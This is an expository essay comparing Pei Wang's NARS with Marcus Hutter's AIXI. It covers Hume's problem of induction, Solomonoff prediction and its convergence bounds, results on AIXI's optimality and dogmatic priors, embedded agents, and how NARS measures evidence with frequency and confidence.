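# NARS and other non-AIXI designs for general intelligence: learning without a guarantee that the future resembles the past

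## Learning without knowing that the future will resemble the past

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a design for a general-purpose artificial intelligence. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked on it since the mid-1980s. He assumes that the system has too little knowledge, time and memory to solve its problems perfectly, and that it has to learn from experience anyway. Mathematical theories of learning usually include a theorem that a learner will do well if its environment behaves in some specified way. Wang offers no such theorem for NARS, and holds that a system with these limits could not have one.

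The natural comparison is with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. The theorems about AIXI assume that the environment follows a law that a computer program could calculate. It is debatable whether a learner is justified in making such an assumption, and what it can still claim without one. This is a modern version of an eighteenth-century problem about induction, the step from what people have observed to what they have not.

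### A hundred black ravens

Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 ravens, all of them black. Wang uses this example in the lecture notes *Evidence and Uncertainty*. Nearly everyone would expect the next raven to be black too. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and again more briefly in 1748, David Hume asked what justifies such a prediction.

The philosopher Leah Henderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The birdwatcher's inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because denying it involves no contradiction. We can conceive of a white raven after a hundred black ones. Experience cannot establish the principle either, because the argument would be circular. The birdwatcher could point out that the same sort of prediction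 came true at the tenth raven, at the fiftieth, and on countless occasions that had nothing to do with birds. But those past successes support the next prediction only if methods that worked before will go on working, which already assumes that the future resembles the past.

Some philosophers think a circular defense of induction is harmless, since any fundamental way of reasoning can only be defended by using it. But bad methods can be defended in the same way. A counterinductivist, who always expects past patterns to reverse, might predict a white raven a hundred times and be wrong every time. By the counterinductivist's own rule, those failures are a reason to expect success next time.

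Hume thought that people make predictions out of custom or habit, and that no argument underlies this habit. He regarded it as a natural instinct, possibly more dependable than reasoning, and did not conclude that people should stop making predictions.

Another difficulty is that the future resembles the past in some respects but not others. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one. A learner that extends patterns therefore needs some view about which patterns will continue.

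### How much to assume about the world

A regularity assumption is a claim about the environment that a proof of successful learning relies on. It makes the idea that the future resembles the past precise enough to use in a theorem.

A proof that learning works has to assume something that favours some futures over others. If ravens can only be black or white and every sequence of colours is equally likely, then exactly half of the sequences that begin with 100 black ravens continue with a black one, so the 100 observations don't help a birdwatcher predict the next colour. The No-Free-Lunch theorems of machine learning generalise this result to show that every learning algorithm does as well as random guessing when averaged evenly over all possible futures.

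A strong way of doing that is to assume a known family of probability distributions. The textbook case is an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. If every proportion is equally likely at the outset, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next ball will be black. After $n$ black balls in $N$ draws it is

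$$\frac{n+1}{N+2},$$

so after 100 black balls in 100 draws it is 101/102, or about 0.99. The arithmetic is beyond dispute. What carries over to ravens is less clear, because the calculation assumes that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability (statisticians call this exchangeability). A birdwatcher who walks from a forest of black ravens to an island of white ones has left the urn model behind, and nothing in the first hundred sightings need have given any warning.

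A much weaker assumption is that the environment follows some computable law. For the ravens, this means some program can calculate the correct probability of the next colour from the colours so far. An urn satisfies this assumption if a program can calculate its proportion of colours. So does a world in which ravens are black up to the hundredth sighting and white at every prime-numbered sighting after that. A learner that assumes only computability must allow for both possibilities.

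The assumption that data come from a computable process is general enough that some researchers treat it as no assumption at all. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg disagrees in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). He argues that calling computability universal commits one to the view that people can only ever encounter sequences generated by a computable process, which is a claim about nature and hard to evaluate. He also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that computability limits statisticians but, as far as anyone knows, not nature.

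AIXI belongs at this point on the scale. Hutter described it in detail in a 2005 book, building on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the weighted hypotheses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, lists the computability of the environment among AIXI's core assumptions. It also notes that AIXI itself is not computable. No machine can run it, though algorithms can approximate it.

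Wang places NARS at the far end of the scale, where a learner makes no regularity assumption. He does write that an adaptive system works "under the assumption" that its future experience will be similar to its past, but this describes how the system behaves. It extends old patterns to new cases because Wang built it to do so. No one uses the assumption to prove that the predictions will come true, and Wang denies that similarity between past and future can be guaranteed, even probabilistically.

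### Too little knowledge, time and memory

Wang leaves out a regularity assumption because of his view of the conditions in which intelligence operates. Under this view, which he calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), the system is finite, works in real time, and is open.

"Finite" means that the system has a roughly constant capacity to process and store information. Every physical machine meets this requirement, but Wang also requires the system to manage the shortage itself. His example, in the online book section *Intelligence under restriction*, is saving a file to a full disk. On an ordinary computer the user decides what to delete, but under AIKR the system must decide.

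Real time means that new tasks may arrive at any moment, even while the system is busy, and each comes with some time pressure. A correct answer can be of little use if it comes late, as when a driver works out the right motorway exit a minute after passing it. Conventional programs handle this pressure badly. Wang observes that if an algorithm takes three seconds, a user who can wait only two usually gets nothing, while waiting four seconds longer than necessary brings no extra benefit.

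Openness means that a system under AIKR may restrict the form of what it is told or asked, as a person who knows only English does, but not the content. The birdwatcher may hear from a friend that there are white ravens on the island, or be asked a question that birdwatching could never settle. Many computer systems reject information that conflicts with what they already hold, but a system under AIKR has to handle it sensibly.

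A system can have limited resources without satisfying AIKR. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but enough for every sum it accepts. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) allows that, even under AIKR, some tasks are simple enough for the system's available knowledge and time. Wang also argues that a system can solve a problem despite insufficient knowledge and resources, because the insufficiency exists when it starts on the task. At that moment it has no procedure that it knows will work, and no time to try every possibility.

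If the future may contain anything, no amount of past evidence can guarantee that a prediction will come true. And if the system has to skip some relevant possibilities, it may miss a better answer.

### Instinct, drift and adaptation

Wang rejects the conclusion that any strategy is as good as any other under AIKR. His reason depends on how a system's behaviour changes over time. In the book chapter *A New Approach Toward AI*, he distinguishes three kinds of system. An instinctive system never changes its behaviour. An erratic system changes, but not because of its experience; an example is a program whose settings drift at random. An adaptive system changes according to its experience, in an attempt to carry out its tasks better.

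In *Intelligence defined*, Wang applies the term "instinctive" to most animals and to conventional computer systems, however capable they are. A chess program with fixed rules for choosing moves is instinctive even if it beats every human player. Wang suggests in *Intelligence as adaptation* that an adaptive system might begin with no procedure for playing chess and learn the game. Its way of playing would then depend on the games it had encountered.

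Adaptive systems have an advantage only in environments that change, but slowly enough for experience to remain useful. In a constant environment, where the same action always has the same result, Wang recommends an instinctive system built for the job because it will be more efficient and reliable. In a completely random environment, all systems do equally badly in the long run.

Wang builds his definition of intelligence from these pieces. Its shortest form is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Each half excludes some systems. A controller that tunes one or two settings may count as adaptive, but few people would call it intelligent. A system that lacks knowledge and doesn't try to learn behaves as though it already knew enough.

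The definition counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation even if it fails. Suppose the birdwatcher, after a hundred black ravens, stops checking the colour of distant birds and logs every raven as black. On the island of white ravens, this makes the records less accurate than before. In Wang's terms the change was still adaptive, because past experience supported it at the time. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, Wang's 1995 doctoral thesis at Indiana University, was slightly stricter. It counts a change as adaptation only if the change helps the system to work better, provided that the environment is relatively stable. The 2019 article drops the requirement that the change must help.

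NARS is Wang's attempt to build a system that fits the definition. By his own account, almost all the ideas were in his 1986 master's thesis at Peking University. The "non-axiomatic" in its name contrasts it with axiomatic systems, whose designers give them permanent truths at the start, along with rules that never lead from truth to falsehood. Wang (2025) explains in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* that NARS has no permanent truths; its beliefs summarise its experience, and new evidence can change any of them. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), a paper on the system's logic, follows the same principle. The software has several versions. Wang's biography at Digital Futures, a Swedish research centre, mentions the open-source project OpenNARS, and *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version for practical, real-time work.

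### Four things that people call a guarantee

Comparing NARS with AIXI is harder than it should be, because writers on learning use "guarantee" for at least four different things.

- Convergence to the truth: if the environment satisfies the regularity assumption, the learner's predictions approach the correct ones as observations accumulate.
- Bounded regret: judged in hindsight, the learner has done worse than the best method in a stated comparison class by no more than a stated amount.
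- Coherence: the learner's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, so that they fit together, whatever the world is like.
- Support by the available evidence: each conclusion follows, by rules laid down in advance, from the evidence that the system has and has had time to consult.

Wang claims only that evidence supports NARS's conclusions, not that they will prove true. In the lecture notes with the ravens, he calls a conclusion valid when the available evidence supports it, and adds that a system short of resources can draw on only part of its past. After a hundred black ravens, "the next raven will be black" is valid in this sense. If the next raven is white, the conclusion was false but still valid when it was drawn. NARS would then count the white raven as evidence against its belief that ravens are black, and keep a weaker version of that belief.

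## Solomonoff prediction and AIXI

Solomonoff prediction provably converges to the truth, the kind of guarantee that Wang does without. The mathematical results are much weaker for AIXI, which uses the same method to choose actions.

### Programs from coin flips

A birdwatcher can record ravens as a string of bits, writing 1 for a black raven and 0 for a white one. Solomonoff's universal prior gives each string the probability that a computer would print it when running a program whose bits were chosen by coin flips.

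The computer here is a universal Turing machine, an idealised machine with unlimited memory that can run any program. Most random strings of bits do nothing useful as programs, but a few make the machine print something. The chance that coin flips spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand attempts and a 20-bit program about once in a million. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the sum of these chances over every program whose output begins with $x$:

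$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that the program $p$ makes the machine $U$ print a string that begins with $x$. The sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of another program in the sum.

To predict the next raven, the birdwatcher works out what share of $M(x)$ comes from programs that go on to print a 1:

$$M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only four programs print anything.

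| What the program prints | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Black every time | 3 bits | 16/128 |
| White every time | 3 bits | 16/128 |
| Black and white in turn, starting with black | 5 bits | 4/128 |
| Black three times, then white for ever | 7 bits | 1/128 |

Before the first sighting, the programs that start with black have 21/37 of the total weight, so the probability of black is 0.57. A black raven eliminates "white every time", and the probability that the next raven is black rises to 17/21, or 0.81. A second black raven eliminates the alternating program. Both remaining programs predict black for the third sighting, so the probability is now 1. After three black ravens, the two programs make different predictions, and the probability of a fourth black raven falls to 16/17, or 0.94. If the fourth raven is white, only the 7-bit program is left, and it predicts white from then on.

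A real universal machine has infinitely many programs that fit any record, so the predictor never becomes completely certain. Researchers often write it in another form, which gives the same probabilities up to a constant factor and includes hypotheses such as "each raven has a 90% chance of being black":

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

In this formula, $\nu(x)$ is the probability of the record $x$ under the hypothesis $\nu$. The exponent $K(\nu)$ is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because any program that prints them must more or less contain them. But $K(\nu)$ is low for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because a short program can compute the probability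 of any sequence of flips under that hypothesis.

### Never much worse than any hypothesis

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. So for every hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

This property, dominance, sounds trivial, but most of the theory follows from it. Suppose a predictor pays a penalty of $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability $p$. This penalty is the log loss. An event with probability 1/2 costs one bit, an event with probability 1/8 costs three, and a certainty costs nothing. Over a whole record the penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the record. Taking logarithms of the inequality above therefore yields

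$$\text{loss of }\xi\ \le\ \text{loss of }\nu+K(\nu).$$

The mixture loses at most $K(\nu)$ bits more than $\nu$, however long the record. In the toy case, suppose three black ravens come first and then only white ones. The 7-bit program predicts this perfectly, so it loses nothing. The mixture loses $\log_2 37$, or about 5.2 bits, which is within the 7-bit bound. It loses nothing more after the fourth raven.

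The inequality, an example of bounded regret, holds for every sequence, whether or not a computable law generated it. If every hypothesis in the mixture predicts a sequence badly, the mixture may too.

### Approaching the true probabilities

For the stronger result, suppose that the ravens' colours do come from some computable probability distribution $\mu$, which the birdwatcher does not know. Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error in 1978. In the notation of Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, up to an additive constant that does not depend on $\mu$, it is

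$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the gap between the predicted and the true probability of a white raven, given the record $x_{<t}$ of all earlier sightings. By the theorem, the expected square of this gap under $\mu$ has a finite sum over all $t$. The terms of that sum must therefore shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

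If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 100 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 35. Every prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 3,500, even in an endless series. For errors of 0.5 or more, the limit is about 139.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the mixture's log loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits on any sequence. If $\mu$ generates the data, the expected excess in each round is at least twice the squared gap between the two predictions (in natural-logarithm units, hence the $\ln 2$). Summing over the rounds gives the theorem. Without the assumption that a computable $\mu$ generates the data, the bound on the loss still holds, but it no longer implies that the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities.

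The assumption can be relaxed a little, since the law need not be computable as long as a computable method can learn to predict its results. For example, Laplace's rule of succession, which is computable, learns to predict a coin even if no program can calculate the coin's bias. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show that whenever some computable predictor converges in this way, the universal mixture does too.

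The theorem doesn't restrict when the errors happen. Suppose ravens are black up to the billionth sighting and white afterwards. A program for this world needs only about 30 more bits than a program for "black every time", because it has to store the number a billion. The mixture can predict black almost perfectly for a billion sightings and then make a run of bad mistakes without exceeding the bound.

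Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a bound on future errors that depends on the observations so far. It replaces $K(\mu)$ with $K(\mu\mid x_{1:n})$, the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that can use the first $n$ observations as input, plus a small term for $n$ itself. Their example is a complicated picture of about a million bits that repeats forever. At the start, the bound allows about a million errors. Once the predictor has seen the picture, a short program that copies it can produce the rest of the sequence, so the bound becomes very small. If the future is unlike the past, the bound stays large. They conclude that the result takes account of how uniform nature is without assuming Hume's uniformity of nature.

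That seems a fair description of the formula, but no one can calculate the new term without knowing $\mu$, so the birdwatcher cannot tell whether few or many errors remain.

The bounds also imply that after $n$ black ravens, the predicted probability of a white one is roughly proportional to $2^{-K(n)}$, which is larger when $n$ is a simple number. So the predictor gives a white raven a higher probability after exactly 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this odd result by arguing that simple numbers do turn up more often at points where something changes. They add that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen, and that averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks.

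### Incomputability and the choice of machine

Like AIXI, this predictor is not computable. Sterkenburg explains why with a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and, at each step, choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor loses at least one bit in every round and never converges. So no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence.

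The mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970 by allowing a slightly wider class of hypotheses, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The universal mixture itself belongs to this class. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a program can't approximate the ratio from below. It can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but no one can tell how close the latest estimate is. Anyone who needs a prediction by a certain time must therefore stop at some estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

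Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. No computer can play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but programmers approximated that search well enough for Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison offers much guidance. With a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff prediction. Every runnable approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, which is convergence on all computable sequences.

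The choice of machine is also a problem, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the two languages, a constant that doesn't matter over an infinite sequence but can matter a great deal on a finite record. Somebody could design a universal machine that prints any given string, however complicated, from a one-bit program, or one that predicts whatever colour they like from a short record of ravens.

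Such machines are contrived, and Rathmanner and Hutter propose using only "natural" ones, which have no built-in bias towards complicated strings. A machine might count as natural if a short program can simulate it on an agreed reference machine. They acknowledge that no reference machine has been agreed on and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. As a practical remedy, they suggest starting the record with everything already known, perhaps all of science, so that the record is never short.

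In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff prediction are incompatible. Defenders tend to say that the choice of machine matters less and less as data accumulate, and that computable approximations deal with incomputability. But the approximations do not behave like the ideal in the long run, so there is no reason to expect the choice of machine to matter less and less for them.

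### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, and its supporters often present it as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument for this starts with no preference for simplicity. They assume that some program of at most 100 bits generates the world, and they treat every 100-bit string as equally likely. A 3-bit program that ignores whatever follows its third bit accounts for $2^{97}$ of those strings, because the other 97 bits can be anything. A 7-bit program accounts for $2^{93}$, so the shorter program is 16 times as probable.

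Sterkenburg makes two objections. One is that the definition doesn't need a fair coin. A biased coin, or many other random sources, would define the same family of universal predictors, and with a biased coin a program's weight would not depend on its length alone. So the link between weight and simplicity comes from one way of describing the predictors.

His more important objection is that the convergence theorem does not depend on simplicity. The proof uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. If we swapped the weights of "black every time" and "black three times, then white for ever" in the toy case, the mixture would still end up predicting correctly in either world.

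The weights do affect how fast the mixture learns, since its total loss can exceed that of a hypothesis with weight $w$ by up to $-\log_2 w$ bits. The weights cannot all be equal, because equal weights over infinitely many hypotheses would have to be zero. Rathmanner and Hutter add that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker, but "about" leaves out the machine-dependent constants mentioned earlier. A learner whose prior favoured some complicated laws would learn those laws faster. Whether it is better to favour simple laws depends on which kind of world the learner is in, and Sterkenburg seems right that the theorem cannot settle this.

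### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that respond to what the agent does. With $a_k$ for the action in cycle $k$, and $e_k$ for the observation and reward $r_k$ that follow it (together called a percept), Hutter's rule for choosing the action is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\ \max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\ \max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

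The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum is the universal prior again. It adds up the weights of all the environment programs $q$ that would return the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$. Programs that contradict what has already happened drop out.
- The bracket $(r_k+\dots+r_m)$ is the total reward in one possible future, up to a final cycle $m$, the agent's horizon.
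- Each remaining $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come back, because the agent doesn't control them.
- Each $\max$ picks the best action for that point, given everything that would have happened by then.

AIXI takes the action that begins the best plan, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

As an example, suppose a birdwatcher scores half a point for each day in the forest and has never been to the island. Only two programs are in play. Under a 3-bit program the island is worth nothing, and under a 7-bit program it is worth a full point a day. Their weights are 16/17 and 1/17. One day on the island would settle the matter, and the birdwatcher could then go wherever the score was higher. With $h$ days left, trying the island has an expected score of

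$$\frac{1}{17}\,h+\frac{16}{17}\cdot\frac{h-1}{2},$$

against $h/2$ for staying in the forest. The trip is worth it only if $h$ is more than 16.

AIXI explores in this way whenever the information is likely to bring more reward than exploring gives up, with no separate bonus for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though other agents may do better in particular environments.

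### Where exploration stops

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter claimed that AIXI was universally optimal, meaning that no program would learn or solve problems significantly faster, and he hoped to make this claim rigorous. He also recognised that the error bounds for prediction have no general counterpart for agents.

Predicting a raven's colour doesn't change it, but a single action can lose an agent all later reward. Suppose an environment has two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the other to a reward of 0. In another environment the doors are swapped, so no agent can choose well in both.

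An agent also learns only about what it tries. AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards converge to the truth, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. For example, if the birdwatcher always plans ten days ahead, the island never looks worth the trip. More days in the forest provide no new evidence about the island, so the birdwatcher would never find out if it were worth a full point a day.

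Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for long-run success. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable in every environment in the class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to do so on average over time, so it can keep making bad mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

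Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no agent that chooses its actions deterministically can meet the strong standard. In their example, a world has two actions: "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" always gives 0. An agent that meets the strong standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second world is identical until that time, but from then on a sufficiently long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows. The agent never makes such a run, so it can't tell the two worlds apart, and it keeps collecting at most 1/2 per step when it could have had future rewards with a value of at least 3/4.

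Some agents that discount future rewards by a fixed percentage per step meet the weak standard in every deterministic computable environment, but no computable deterministic agent can. If agents look further and further ahead as they get older, there may be none that meet it.

Random exploration gets around the impossibility proof. It lets an agent explore less and less without ever stopping for good, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq that explores more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Inq's prospects approach the best possible, with probability 1, in every computable environment. Their proof requires that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

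This guarantees convergence for an acting agent, again assuming computability, but the guarantee is less attractive than it sounds. Lattimore and Hutter observe that an agent that enters a state with terrible rewards and no way out counts as optimal from then on, since nothing could do better from there. Thorough exploration makes an agent more likely to enter such a state. Another of these agents, BayesExp, is Lattimore's version of AIXI with extra exploration. To meet the weak standard, it has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

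### A prior that fixes behaviour

That last point comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper seriously weakened the claims made for AIXI, which Hutter himself had proposed.

The paper's main construction is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, meaning a rule for picking actions, such as "always stay in the forest". It uses an environment that behaves exactly like the usual universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this punishment "hell". The environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so it already has some weight in the mixture, and they choose a universal machine that gives it much more.

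Suppose the weight on hell is 99%. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can reduce that weight. If the best possible future is worth 1, departing from the policy has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The birdwatcher therefore stays in the forest for life and never gets evidence that the fear was groundless.

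This prior is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every hypothesis. It would do no lasting harm in pure prediction, because the ravens keep arriving whatever the predictor expects, but in an agent the bias can last forever. Leike and Hutter mention a task with a reward for each correctly guessed bit, where a dogmatic prior could make AIXI guess only a third of the bits correctly, compared with half for random guessing. The problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because threats about the distant future then can't affect it.

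Ruling out unnatural machines does not obviously help. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the rigged machine needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to simulate the rigged one depends mainly on the complexity of the policy and of the ordinary machine, and a policy like "do nothing" is very simple. So requiring that the two machines can simulate each other with few extra bits may still allow some dogmatic priors.

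The same paper shows that Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved this of AIXI, but Leike and Hutter proved that it is true of every policy, including one that does nothing. If a rival beats a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point. There is a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice and 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in all of them.

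AIXI remains optimal only under its own prior, and that optimality depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal prior, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition. Leike and Hutter show that under a different universal prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

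They also identify an exception, a class of environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. There, a Bayesian agent that becomes more and more far-sighted does approach the best possible performance. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike likewise links the danger of dogmatic priors to environments where recovery is impossible. So a strong guarantee for an acting agent seems to need an assumption that mistakes are recoverable as well as one about computability.

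### Agents inside their environment

AIXI also assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but isn't part of the game. A real machine is part of the world, so events there can change how it works.

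AIXI's regularity assumption, that the environment is computable, fails when one AIXI agent meets another. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an environment containing a second AIXI agent therefore lies outside the first agent's class of hypotheses, and the theorems about learning no longer apply.

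One remedy is to have the agent treat its own actions as more data to predict, together with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and test it on about the simplest environment possible, one that returns whatever bit the agent has just chosen. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never properly learns this rule. The sequences are ones that an adversary might pick, and joint AIXI might never produce them itself. They also show that the trouble goes away for deterministic environments if one rescales the predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1. (In the universal mixture they add up to slightly less, because some programs stop printing.)

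A more promising approach gives the environments access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Agents that use it belong to their own class of hypotheses, so they can reason about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this idea to solve the "grain of truth" problem of finding a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player gives some probability to what the others actually do. The solution covers every computable game, even when the players don't know the rules. Some of the strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, though again without indicating how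 close it has come.

Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, but they see one serious limitation, which is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. Hutter had earlier proposed AIXItl, a variant with limits on time and program length, and other researchers have built rougher approximations that run on ordinary computers.

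## How NARS measures evidence and learns from it

Unlike Solomonoff prediction, which starts with every computable hypothesis and discards those that contradict the data, NARS forms statements from the terms that appear in its experience. It attaches two numbers to each statement to summarise the evidence so far.

### What counts as evidence

In Narsese, the formal language of NARS, the simplest statement joins two terms with an arrow. "$S \to P$" means roughly "S is a kind of P", as in "raven → bird". In *The Core Logic*, a chapter of his 2006 book *Rigid Flexibility*, Wang calls this relation inheritance and defines it by two properties. Every term is a kind of itself, and the relation carries through a chain, so if ravens are birds and birds are animals, ravens are animals.

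Wang then describes an idealised logic in which statements are either true or false. Each term has an extension, which contains more specific terms, and an intension, which contains more general ones. If ravens are birds, everything in the extension of "raven" is also in the extension of "bird". Everything in the intension of "bird" is also in the intension of "raven", so if birds are egg-layers, ravens are too.

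Real experience is rarely so tidy, and Wang uses partial overlap as evidence. Writing $S^E$ for the extension of $S$ and $S^I$ for its intension, the amounts of positive and negative evidence for "S is a kind of P" are

$$w^+=|S^E\cap P^E|+|P^I\cap S^I|,\qquad w^-=|S^E-P^E|+|P^I-S^I|.$$

The vertical bars count the terms in a set, and the total evidence is $w=w^++w^-$. For "ravens are black things", each black raven adds one to $w^+$ and each white raven adds one to $w^-$. A black cat or a green shirt adds nothing. General properties count in the same way as instances. For "dolphins are fish", swimming is positive evidence because both do it, and having gills is negative evidence because fish have them and dolphins don't.

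The idealised logic treats whatever the system has not learned as false, but *Anti-Goal Reasoning* explains that NARS itself treats a statement outside its memory as unknown. A raven that flies past in the dark is therefore no evidence either way about the colour of ravens.

The counts record the system's encounters, which may be a poor sample of the world. Wang imagines someone who lives on a small island with one black swan. Every sighting of that swan counts as new evidence, so "swans are black" ends up with more support than "swans are white", even if the islander has heard that most swans elsewhere are white.

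### Two numbers for each belief

The truth value of a belief in NARS is a pair of numbers, frequency and confidence:

$$f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+k}.$$

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence depends only on the amount of evidence. The constant $k$, called the evidential horizon, is a fixed amount of future evidence that the system compares with its past evidence. Wang usually sets $k$ to 1.

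Wang (2001) explains in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* why one number is not enough to represent a belief's uncertainty. If one system has seen only one crow, a black one, and another has seen 10,000 crows, all black, both have a frequency of 1 for "crows are black". A single white crow would change the first system's belief far more. With $k=1$, the first system's confidence is 0.5 and the second's is 0.9999.

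Wang wanted a measure that is 0 when there is no evidence and rises smoothly toward 1 as evidence comes in. Infinitely many functions do that. He chose the share of evidence the system already has, out of the total it will have after the next $k$ units arrive. He looked only that far ahead because, for a system that always remains open to new evidence, the share of all the evidence it will ever receive that it already has is zero.

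The same horizon gives a range for the frequency. If the next $k$ units of evidence are all negative, the frequency falls to $w^+/(w+k)$, and if they are all positive, it rises to $(w^++k)/(w+k)$. The midpoint of this range is the expectation, $e$, which NARS uses to predict. The figures for the birdwatcher's hundred black ravens are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | 100 black ravens, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
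| Frequency | $w^+/w$ | 1 |
| Confidence | $w/(w+k)$ | 100/101, or 0.990 |
| Frequency interval | $w^+/(w+k)$ to $(w^++k)/(w+k)$ | 0.990 to 1 |
| Expectation | $c(f-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12$ | 0.995 |

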